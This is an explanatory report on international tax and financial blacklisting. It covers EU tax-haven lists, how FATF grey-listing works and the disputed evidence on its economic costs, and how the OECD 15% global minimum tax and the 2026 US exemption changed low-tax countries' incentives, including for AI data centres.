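EU member states have agreed to apply at least one tax penalty to listed places, such as refusing deductions for payments made there, and the EU restricts the use of its development funds in them. The threat of listing has had more effect than the penalties. To avoid being listed, Bermuda, Jersey, the Cayman Islands and several other havens passed laws in 2018 that require certain companies to have local staff, premises and spending. These laws gave the EU a version of the business-activity test that the OECD dropped in 2001, although a company can often satisfy it with a small office.

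The EU does not apply its blacklist to its own members. In 2017 the charity Oxfam judged that Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands would have failed the EU's criteria. The EU first blacklisted the Cayman Islands in February 2020, 18 days after Britain left the union. The official reason was that the islands had missed a deadline for regulating investment funds, and the EU removed them that October after they changed their laws. The October 2025 list included three American territories but not the United States.

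## How does FATF grey-listing work, and how much does it hurt?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, keeps a public "grey list" of countries whose safeguards it finds inadequate. Listing carries no official penalty, yet most listed countries pass the laws FATF asks for, which the early tax blacklists rarely achieved. Listing probably reduces the money coming in from abroad, at least for a few months, but estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to 7.6% of a country's quarterly output. Some political scientists think governments comply mainly because they expect damage that seldom occurs. Several proposals for policing AI use FATF as a model.

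### The standards and the two lists

The G7 created FATF in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits through banks. It now has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. Under these standards, called the 40 Recommendations, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, be able to find out who really owns a company, and require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not a treaty, so no court can enforce them.

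For its first decade FATF relied mostly on peer review. In June 2000, the same month the OECD published its list of 35 tax havens, FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Nauru, Panama and Russia. It added eight more in 2001, and all 23 had left the list by 2006. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) describes the results as mixed, with some places complying fully, some partly and some hardly at all. FATF dropped this list largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) objected.

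The present system dates from 2010 and has two lists. A grey-listed country has serious weaknesses but has agreed to a plan to fix them. When a country is blacklisted, FATF asks all governments to make their banks carry out extra checks on customers and payments linked to it. In the worst cases, FATF also asks for countermeasures, which can include restricting business with the country's banks, according to its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*.

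FATF last revised its lists on 30 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the blacklist still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asks for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. It removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, had 22 names, so 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Of these, only the British Virgin Islands is a major offshore centre.

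### From evaluation to removal

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other governments read a country's laws and visit to see how well those laws work. They rate the country on each of FATF's 40 Recommendations and on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The current round began in 2024 and, according to FATF (2022), should take six years.

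Poor marks lead to a review. Under rules that FATF revised in 2024, a country qualifies if any of the following is true:

- It fails 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It fails three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and terrorist financing.
- Its results are low on at least six of the 11 outcomes.
- Its results are low or moderate on at least nine outcomes, and low on at least two of those.

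A country's evaluation would not trigger a review if the country failed 14 Recommendations, two of them core, and had low results on five outcomes and good results on the other six. Members can also nominate a country for review between evaluations, for instance because it has weakened its laws.

In its reviews, FATF gives priority to its own members, rich countries and places with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). A country under review normally gets a year to improve before FATF names it publicly. If it has not done enough by then, a regional group of reviewers draws up an action plan with deadlines, and the government must commit at a high level to carrying it out. FATF then puts the country on the grey list. *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025), a set of slides from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, shows the same sequence and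 adds that the regional groups meet countries under review three times a year.

FATF can blacklist a country that misses most of its deadlines or stops cooperating. Vietnam is at some risk. *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that the deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's plan passed in May 2025, and that FATF will consider its next step if it sees no real progress by February 2027.

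When a country completes its plan, at least five reviewers visit, usually for two days, to meet ministers, officials and private firms. Under the procedures FATF adopted in 2022, the reviewers have to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government means to keep them. FATF's members then decide whether to remove the country from the grey list.

Monaco recently went through this process. Moneyval, the regional body for much of Europe, published its evaluation in January 2023 and found weaknesses in supervision, money laundering prosecutions and the confiscation of criminal property. During the year of observation, Monaco passed several laws and replaced its financial intelligence unit with a new authority. FATF still listed it in June 2024, because most of the remaining problems concerned whether Monaco used its laws. Under the action plan, Monaco had to seize more property,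 request more seizures abroad, punish firms that broke the rules, and give investigators and judges more resources. Monaco, which does not tax the income of most of its residents, also had to improve its understanding of the risk from income tax fraud committed abroad, and so look harder for money hidden from other countries' tax offices.

In 2025 the European Union put Monaco on its own list of high-risk countries, which requires European banks to make extra checks. FATF gave Monaco's reforms a preliminary pass in June 2026, subject to a visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It removed Monaco from the grey list that October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*), 28 months after listing it, and Monaco did not have to introduce an income tax.

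### Morse's theory of market enforcement

The political scientist Julia Morse has the best-known explanation of why governments comply with the FATF's demands. In a 2019 article and a 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she argues that banks punish listed countries without any government telling them to. She calls this unofficial market enforcement.

A bank in Nairobi that wants to send dollars needs an account at a correspondent bank, usually a large one with an office in New York, which makes the payment for it. Suppose the New York bank earns $200,000 a year from this account and spends $100,000 checking the payments. If FATF then grey-lists Kenya and closer checks raise the cost to $250,000, the New York bank loses money on the account and may close it, even if the Nairobi bank has done nothing wrong. Other banks may lend less or charge more.

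In this account, the pressure on the government comes largely from the country's own banks. The Nairobi bank can't change Kenya's laws, but it can tell the finance ministry what the listing is costing. Banks are often well connected, so their lobbying can move a bill that has been stuck in parliament for years, and passing it helps get the country off the list.

Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing to FATF's standard sooner than other countries did. Thailand is one of her cases. FATF moved it to a more serious list in February 2012, and the country's banks, worried about their foreign business, pressed for new laws. Parliament passed them early in 2013, and FATF removed Thailand from its lists that June. Morse also studied banks' cross-border liabilities, the money they owe to people and firms in other countries. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing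 on Capital Flows*, summarise her estimate as a fall of around 15% to 16%.

The evidence that grey-listing changes laws is stronger than the evidence that it costs countries money. A government may change its laws because its banks are losing business, but also because it is embarrassed or expects losses that haven't happened.

Some of the enforcement is official. The US Treasury tells American banks to take FATF's lists into account when they review their procedures. Britain used to require extra checks on customers in grey-listed countries. Since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), the law has required them automatically only for blacklisted countries, although firms must still do them wherever they see a high risk. If Morse is right that banks act on their own, British banks will probably treat grey-listed countries much as before.

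### How much money stops coming in?

Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the IMF, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 4%. Foreign investment also depends on many other things, including American interest rates, economic growth and the country's credit rating, and researchers disagree about which to control for. Kida and Paetzold chose their controls using lasso, a statistical method that starts with a long list of possible influences and discards those that add little.

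*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), published by the Inter-American Development Bank in April 2026, gives a much lower estimate. It found that listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui also chose their controls by machine learning, then ran a second test that looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that the listing itself had an effect, because a country's slow decline should not produce a sudden drop on exactly that date.

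For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's figure means $1.9 billion less foreign money in a quarter. The newer estimate means $325 million to $650 million less.

The higher figure is hard to believe as a lasting effect, because in many developing countries foreigners bring in less than 7.6% of GDP to begin with. Kida and Paetzold's charts suggest a short shock, with inflows dropping sharply around the listing and recovering over the following quarters. They think investors may overreact at first because they don't know how others will respond. Their separate estimates for the three kinds of inflow add up to 9.5%, well above their 7.6% estimate for the total, which is another sign that the figures are imprecise.

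Lagarda and Verastegui's lower figure is meant to capture only what the formal announcement added, so the whole process may do more harm than they report. An evaluation takes years and FATF publishes its results, so investors can react long before the listing. Kida and Paetzold saw money leaving countries a few quarters before they were listed. But some of that early money may have left because of the weaknesses FATF found, and would have gone without any list.

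Payment data give Morse's theory some independent support. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki counted monthly payments between 2004 and 2014 over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Kida and Paetzold report their finding that a listed country received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number it sent did not change consistently, and payments between listed countries did not fall. Banks outside the listed countries seem to have become more cautious, as Morse would expect, but most payments continued.

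Some of the loss may also last after a country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that removal restored only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows. They suggest that a bank can close a correspondent account quickly but has to spend money to reopen one.

### The case that listing does little financial harm

Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance reran Morse's analysis and found a problem with her sample. She had data on 47 listed countries, but her model also needed figures on inflation, public debt and several other variables. The software dropped every observation that lacked any of these figures, which left 10 listed countries and 656 of the original 3,288 observations.

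Case-Ruchala and Nance then dropped every variable except listing and the adjustments for country and time. This barely changed the estimated fall in liabilities in the small sample. But when they brought back all 47 listed countries, the estimated fall shrank from about 14% to about 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They also found no drop in foreign purchases of shares and bonds, and later found none in direct investment or World Bank aid.

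| Study | Sample | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Banks' cross-border liabilities | Fall of about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Banks' cross-border liabilities | No clear effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | All capital inflows | Fall of 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Several sets of cross-border data | Banking and capital inflows | Fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

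This seriously weakens the 15% estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The margin of error in the larger sample includes a fall of about 6%. Several countries were also already on the list when the data began in 2010, so the data doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison for them.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Bank liabilities are a stock, the total owed at a given time, while the other two studies measure flows, the new money arriving each quarter. Suppose foreigners hold $20 billion in a country's banks and normally add $1 billion a quarter. If a listing halves the new money for two quarters, inflows fall by a total of $1 billion, but the stock ends up only about 5% lower than it would have been. A study of flows would easily detect this, but a study of stocks could miss it. A moderate, fairly short fall in new money would fit most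 of the evidence, though not the finding that inflows stay lower after removal.

The effect also varies widely between countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in developing economies that were very open to trade and foreign capital. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet foreign direct investment rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023. High oil prices and an influx of Russians help explain the rise, so it isn't a clean test of grey-listing, but international banks had good reasons to keep doing business in Dubai. An older study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, by the political scientist Robert Kudrle, found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. The places most like a future AI haven may therefore be among those that listing hurts least.

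Case-Ruchala and Nance attribute the weak effect to how banks make decisions. A bank has to check its customers against dozens of often conflicting lists from different governments and organisations. It can also buy detailed information on individual customers from specialist companies, so learning that a customer lives in a grey-listed country adds little.

If listing does so little harm, governments must have some other reason to comply. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the threat a "rational myth", a term from sociology for a procedure that people trust because it looks expert and methodical, not because they have checked that it works. Finance ministers hear that grey-listing will drive investors away, so they change the law, and each new law makes the threat look more real. The Emirates fit this account quite well. Large sums kept coming in, yet the government made leaving the list a priority,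 raising fines and prosecuting more money launderers.

The payments data suggest that the threat isn't wholly a myth, and both explanations may be partly true. The threat will last if it rests on real losses, because a government that ignores it will still suffer them. If it rests on belief, it could weaken once a few governments stay on the list and nothing much happens to them.

### Laws that change little

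FATF regards its record as a success. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a notice from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Removal shows that a country satisfied the reviewers, but money laundering may have continued as before. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise note that their results measure the financial cost of listing, not whether crime fell.

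The most common complaint is that countries pass laws to get off the list and then don't enforce them. FATF's own figures partly support this. In 2022 it reported that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who owns companies, but only 9% were doing this effectively.

Countries also return to the grey list after leaving it. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, records that FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026. A later notice from the department, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), records the addition of Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June. All four had been on the list in the 2010s and had left it, as had more than half of the 18 countries there now, including Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam.

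FATF replies that it has made the test harder. Its earlier evaluations dealt mainly with laws, and it added the 11 outcomes in 2013 because laws alone had not been enough. A country that passed in 2014 and failed in 2024 may have failed because the examination was stricter, not because its standards slipped. Monaco's plan, which requires more seizures and penalties, is an example of the newer approach. But seizures are still easier to count than the dirty money that gets through, and a government that wants to leave the list can step up enforcement for a year or two. Reviewers will not learn much from two days of meetings about what happens after that.

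### Poor countries and powerful ones

Banks that pull out of a listed country hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. A migrant sending $200 home may pay more for the transfer or find no company that will handle it, and a small exporter may wait weeks for payment. Poor countries are more exposed because they often depend on a handful of correspondent banks, which earn little from them and so lose little by leaving. Poor countries also have fewer officials to write laws and train investigators, so they tend to score badly in evaluations and stay on the list longer.

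FATF changed its criteria in October 2024 partly to deal with this. It will no longer give priority to the world's least developed countries unless its members agree that a country poses a significant risk (FATF, 2024). These countries can also get two years instead of one to improve before being listed. FATF expects the change to halve the number of poorly resourced countries it lists in the current round. The change does not undo earlier listings, and Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on the list. By making the change, FATF also conceded part of its critics' case, since it had been putting a good deal of pressure on countries that mattered little to the international financial system.

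Critics say that powerful countries face no comparable pressure. In its 2016 evaluation, FATF gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on company ownership, but the country stayed off the grey list because its other marks were good enough. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not put Russia on either of its current lists, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

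The decision rules give a country's allies some ability to protect it. If the regional reviewers agree on a proposal, FATF's members can change it only by consensus, so a single ally can't overturn it. But if the reviewers disagree and the wider membership can't settle the matter, the country's status stays the same. A government with several allies among the members is more likely to get that result than Haiti is.

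FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland from 2019 to 2020, Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. Its 2024 criteria prioritize members for review. No G7 country has ever been on the list, and neither has China.

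## Why did low-tax countries adopt a 15% minimum tax?

Low-tax countries adopted the minimum tax because other governments would have collected the money if they hadn't. Since 2024, large multinationals have owed at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a country charges less, others can charge the difference. Ireland, Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates all decided to collect it themselves. Earlier campaigns against tax havens had rewarded whichever held out longest, and the minimum tax removed most of that reward. In January 2026, however, the United States won an exemption for its multinationals from the two main ways foreign governments enforce the minimum.

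### How companies shift profits

Countries divide the right to tax multinationals through a network of treaties that grew out of League of Nations models from 1928 (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Tax law generally treats each company in a group as a separate business, so a group can move profit by having its companies trade with one another.

Suppose a French group sells a patent to its own subsidiary on a zero-tax island, then pays the subsidiary €100 million a year to use it. The French company deducts the payment from its taxable profit, so at a 25% tax rate France loses €25 million a year. The subsidiary pays no tax on the €100 million. The law requires the group to set the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but nobody else has traded that patent, so the tax office has little to compare the price with. Loans between subsidiaries work in much the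 same way, with interest payments instead of patent fees.

Bajpai reports an estimate that governments lose $311 billion a year to profit shifting and $169 billion to rich people hiding money offshore. The automatic exchange of bank data does little to stop profit shifting.

### The three charges

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories, negotiating through the OECD, agreed on a 15% minimum tax. It covers corporate groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years, and the European Union's directive uses the same threshold (EUR-Lex, 2022). The other half of the agreement, which would give countries more of the tax on profits that the largest groups earn from local customers, has stalled.

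The calculation starts with a group's effective tax rate in each country, which is the tax it pays there divided by its profit there. If the rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax:

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − deduction for payroll and tangible assets).

Governments can collect this tax in three ways, in a fixed order. The low-tax country can charge it first, through a domestic top-up. If it doesn't, the country where the group's parent company is based can charge the parent. If neither country does, a backstop lets other countries where the group has subsidiaries raise their tax on those subsidiaries until they have collected the full amount.

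If a group books €100 million of profit on a zero-tax island where it has no staff or plant, the deduction is zero and the top-up tax is €15 million.

| Who applies the rules | Island collects | Parent's country collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Other countries only | €0 | €0 | €15 million | €15 million |
| Other countries and the parent's country | €0 | €15 million | €0 | €15 million |
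| All of them, including the island | €15 million | €0 | €0 | €15 million |

Once another country applies the rules, the company pays €15 million a year whatever the island does. The island can no longer attract the company by charging nothing, and the company has no tax reason to leave if the island starts charging 15%. If the island keeps its rate at zero, a foreign treasury collects the €15 million instead.

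Countries that use the backstop split the money by their shares of the group's employees and tangible assets, weighted equally. If only France and Japan apply it, and France has 60% of the group's employees in the two countries and 40% of its tangible assets, each collects €7.5 million.

### Why the rules don't need everybody's consent

In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, closing havens one by one gets harder because each closure sends customers to the havens that remain. Under the minimum tax, a multinational group that moves its profits to the last zero-tax island still owes 15% on them. The last haven therefore gains no extra customers by holding out, and governments don't need to close all the havens at once.

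The agreement also required little of the havens. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), members do not have to adopt the rules, but they accept that other members may apply them. Bermuda could have left its law unchanged, but it had agreed not to object if Germany taxed a German group's profits in Bermuda.

Tax directives in the European Union need every member's approval, and Hungary held up the minimum tax directive until December 2022. Once it passed, low-tax countries elsewhere could be fairly sure that a large group of rich countries would apply the rules.

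The incentive depends on where multinationals have their parent companies and subsidiaries, not on how many countries adopt the tax. In the example, the parent's country is enough on its own to create the incentive. Under the backstop, a single country where the group has staff or plant could in principle collect the whole €15 million, though it might take several years if the local subsidiary is small. Selling to customers in a country doesn't by itself bring a group within that country's backstop.

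Fair Tax Mark's *Latest analysis of impact of 15% Global Minimum Tax on large multinationals* reports an OECD estimate from early 2024 that about 90% of the groups large enough to qualify would be subject to the tax by 2025, although only 45 jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, had adopted the rules or announced plans to. The EU, Britain, Japan and a few other large markets were enough to cover most of these groups because most multinationals have subsidiaries there. But the OECD made the estimate before the American exemption, when the backstop could still apply to American groups.

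### What the low-tax places did

| Place | Usual corporate tax rate before | Rate for large groups | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 12.5% | 15% | January 2024 |
| Barbados | 1% to 5.5% | 15% | January 2024 |
| Bermuda | 0% | 15% | January 2025 |
| Guernsey and Jersey | 0% for most companies | 15% | January 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9%, introduced in 2023 | 15% | January 2025 |

Barbados shows how much the incentive changed. In 2019, under pressure to stop giving foreigners better terms than residents, it cut its general corporate rate from 30% to no more than 5.5%, so that everybody got the low rate. The minimum tax then led Barbados to raise the general rate to 9% and add a top-up to 15% for large groups.

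Ireland refused to join the agreement until October 2021, when negotiators changed "at least 15%" to "15%", which reassured it that the minimum would not keep rising. It kept the 12.5% rate for smaller companies. The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple.

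Bermuda had never had a corporate income tax. Its government expected the new one to raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year, when its total revenue had been little more than $1 billion. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey all expected large windfalls. They had worried that multinationals would leave, but Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, said fewer than 10% were relocating because of the tax. This is what the example predicts, since a company that leaves Guernsey for another zero-tax island usually saves nothing.

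Some havens did not adopt the minimum tax. The Cayman Islands still had no corporate tax in 2025, but their main business is investment funds, which the rules largely exempt.

The minimum tax was aimed at havens, but it has made several of them richer. Andrew Leahey, a tax scholar whom Speck quotes, argues that the better test is whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits. The French patent example suggests that the second is true. Moving €100 million of profit from France to the island used to save the group €25 million a year and now saves €10 million. That saving is still large enough to justify the legal fees, so a 15% minimum can reduce profit shifting but won't end it while the big economies charge much more.

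The official estimates are consistent with this. The OECD (2026) modelled the effects and estimates that profit shifting will eventually fall by between 22.6% and 44.6%. It expects effective tax rates to rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points in "investment hubs", meaning places with unusually large foreign investment for the size of their economies.

*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper, also provides some evidence from 2024, the first year of the tax. It compared multinational groups with revenue just above €750 million, which have to pay, with groups just below, which don't. If the two sets had been changing in similar ways before 2024, a gap that opened afterwards is probably due to the tax. According to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), the effective tax rates of the groups that have to pay rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. The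 OECD found no significant fall in their investment or employment.

The OECD estimated from this that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. More than 60 countries and territories now apply the rules. The revenue figure is less certain than the tax-rate result because groups near the threshold are far smaller than the technology and drug companies that shift the most profit. One year is also too short to show where companies will put their next factories, and most countries did not start using the backstop until 2025.

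Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, argues that the costs are strikingly large for such modest revenue. First-year revenue did fall short of the $155 billion to $192 billion a year that the OECD had forecast before the tax began, but that forecast was for what the tax would eventually raise. The complaint about cost is stronger, because thousands of companies have to calculate the tax for every country where they operate, including many where they owe nothing.

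### Competition through subsidies

A government that must charge 15% tax can still give some of the money back, but the form of the payment matters. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country, owes €15 million in tax, and has no payroll or plant to deduct. The government wants to return €10 million.

An ordinary €10 million tax credit would cut the company's tax from €15 million to €5 million and its effective rate to 5%. The company would then owe a €10 million top-up, which would wipe out the benefit. A refundable credit is one the government pays in cash within four years if the company owes too little tax to use it. The rules treat this credit as income, much like a grant. The company's profit therefore rises from €100 million to €110 million while its tax stays at €15 million, so its effective rate is 13.6% and the top-up is €1.5 million. The company keeps €8.5 million of the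 €10 million credit.

Many low-tax countries have therefore turned to refundable credits. Ireland raised its research credit from 25% to 30% of spending when the minimum tax began, and to 35% for 2026. The Emirates announced their 15% tax in December 2024 along with plans for a refundable research credit of 30% to 50%. Singapore introduced a credit that can refund up to half the cost of certain investments. The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, home to two of the world's largest drug companies, chose direct support instead. In 2025 its voters approved a fund of 150 million to 500 million francs a year, mainly for innovation by local companies.

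The January 2026 package made some incentives even more generous. A company can now count certain tax breaks as tax paid, up to a limit based on its payroll and tangible assets. If the company in the example had enough staff or equipment, its effective rate would stay at 15% and it would keep the full €10 million. To qualify, a tax break must be open to taxpayers generally rather than negotiated with one company, and it must depend on spending or the quantity of physical goods produced rather than on profit.

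The package caps this relief at 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is greater. A company can instead choose a cap of 1% of the assets' book value, which Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* describes as a five-year commitment. The caps prevent a group with no staff or tangible assets on an island from using the relief there. Countries still compete for multinationals, but increasingly by subsidizing laboratories and equipment. A small island could once offer a zero rate at almost no cost to itself, but it can't easily match a large country's subsidies.

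### Why the tax bears harder on paper profits than on data centres

The deduction for payroll and tangible assets exists because both are presumed to be good indicators of genuine economic activity, according to *Substance-Based Income Exclusion*. The deductible percentages started higher and fall each year until they reach 5%. For 2026, the British law *Transitional relief for substance-based income exclusion* (2023) sets them at 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of tangible assets, the same as the OECD's figures.

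A data centre with €10 billion of buildings, chips and power equipment could therefore shelter €740 million of profit a year from the top-up. A payroll of 200 people at €100,000 each would add less than €2 million to that.

If the data centre were in a zero-tax country and earned €1 billion a year, the €740 million deduction would leave €260 million subject to the top-up. The tax would be €39 million, or 3.9% of the profit. A group that booked the same profit on a zero-tax island where it had no staff or plant would owe €150 million. If the data centre earned €740 million or less, it would owe nothing, and the country could keep its zero rate without any other government collecting the difference.

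This advantage shrinks as the equipment ages, because the deduction is a percentage of the equipment's book value. Suppose €6 billion of the total went on chips written off over five years, and €4 billion on buildings and power equipment written off over twenty. If the centre opened at the start of 2026, its average book value in 2029 would be €5.1 billion. At that year's rate of 6.6%, the deduction would be about €337 million, less than half the original amount. An owner who keeps replacing the chips would lose much less. Only the company with the equipment on its books gets the deduction, so a developer that rents computing as a service gets nothing from it directly, though the cloud company might charge less.

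The new treatment of incentives also helps data centres. Under a cap of 1% of assets, a data centre with €10 billion of assets could receive up to €100 million of tax breaks in the first year. A credit for construction costs could qualify, but a credit for each unit of computing sold probably could not, because computing is not a physical good. Some countries may not need these allowances because the rate they offer already meets the minimum. Argentina, for example, offers large AI projects a 15% rate.

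The minimum tax therefore does little to stop a country from using low taxes to attract data centres. Its designers meant to let countries keep competing for real investment, and an AI data centre, which has billions of euros of equipment and few staff, benefits from the asset deduction about as much as any business could.

### The American exemption

The Biden administration pushed hard for the 2021 agreement, but Congress never adopted its rules. The United States has had its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits since 2017. It applies to each company's combined foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

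Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 28% and another €100 million on a zero-tax island. In simplified form, the American tax for 2026 is 12.6% of the €200 million, or €25.2 million. The group can subtract 90% of the €28 million it paid abroad, also €25.2 million, so it owes no American tax on these profits. The OECD rules apply the 15% minimum to each country separately, so under them the group would owe €15 million on the island profits.

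On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and ordered the Treasury to draw up options for retaliation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included section 899, which would have been very expensive for foreign owners of American shares and businesses. It would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries with "unfair" taxes, including the backstop, by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points.

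In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents, and Congress dropped section 899 at the Treasury's request. According to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*, the dispute over tariffs and American opposition to taxes on digital services added to the pressure for a full agreement. Temporary protections for American groups were also due to expire at the end of 2025. Some EU members were still objecting in December, but the OECD's members reached agreement on 5 January 2026.

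Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, foreign governments can't use the parent's charge or the backstop against groups with American parents for financial years starting in 2026 or later. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the justification is that American law is already robust enough in its treatment of domestic and foreign profits. Other countries can qualify if they have, among other things, a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a broad tax on their companies' foreign income. They must also show no material risk that their multinationals will pay less than 15% on their foreign profits as a whole. Because this test applies to combined foreign profits, a group can still pay very little in one haven.

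Domestic top-ups still apply to American groups. Ireland can still charge Apple 15%, and the United States must credit that tax as it does other foreign taxes. The exemption matters most where no domestic top-up exists. In the example, an island that charges 15% collects €15 million from the American group, but if it charges nothing, no other country collects anything. A zero rate can therefore attract American companies again, and the last haven to offer one could gain a lot.

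City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* points out that a haven can't lower the rate for Americans alone, because a domestic top-up counts under the rules only if it treats all groups alike. A haven with mostly American investment could abandon the top-up, but other countries would then collect the tax on its European and Japanese customers. If it had €1 billion of American profits and €1 billion of European profits, it would give up €300 million a year and need to recover that in fees and wages from new American business. The windfalls that havens were still reporting in October 2026 give them a strong reason to keep the top-up.

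The arrangement has since become part of other countries' law. RegFollower reports that the European Commission confirmed on 12 January 2026 that the exemption applies under the EU directive. Liechtenstein, which has applied the minimum tax since January 2024, has proposed matching changes to its law. The OECD's members must review by 2029 whether the exemption has given some groups an unfair advantage. They will look for groups that have moved their headquarters to qualify, and for profits building up in low-tax places that have no domestic top-up tax.

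Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what the exemption costs. According to EY, OECD officials estimated in July 2026 that the minimum tax would raise $91 billion to $155 billion a year after accounting for the exemption and the new treatment of incentives. The old forecast was $155 billion to $192 billion, but the difference doesn't measure the cost of the exemption because the OECD had also updated its data and model.

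Alex Cobham, chief executive of the Tax Justice Network, complains in the group's *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms* that the OECD and its members have not quantified the losses. The group says American firms' tax avoidance already costs France $14 billion a year, Germany $16 billion and Britain $9 billion. The exemption might add a little or a lot to these existing losses, depending on how many havens keep their domestic top-ups.

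European governments can still tax the local profits of American subsidiaries and top up that tax to 15%, so Cobham goes too far in accusing them of forfeiting their right to tax businesses inside their own borders. They have given up the power to tax those subsidiaries for profits that the group books in a haven. A fairer objection is that a French group now faces the 15% test in every country, while its American competitor can average across countries. If the advantage is large enough, some groups may engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving their headquarters to the United States, using the world's largest economy as a refuge.

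Supporters of the exemption mostly argue that the alternative was worse. The OECD's business advisory body credits the deal with reducing the risk of double taxation and averting retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026). The European Commission says the deal stabilises the system and safeguards minimum taxation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package*. They have a point, because a trade war over the backstop might have led several governments to abandon the tax. But the rules still held small countries to 15% more firmly than they held the United States, since a country like Bermuda could not threaten damaging retaliation.

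### The talks on a United Nations tax convention

Many developing countries had objected to the OECD's leadership long before the exemption. They have less influence there than rich members over rules that affect their revenue. The charge on the parent company also sends money to the countries where multinationals have their headquarters, most of which are rich. A poorer country can collect the tax first through a domestic top-up, but this requires a complicated law and officials who can check the companies' calculations.

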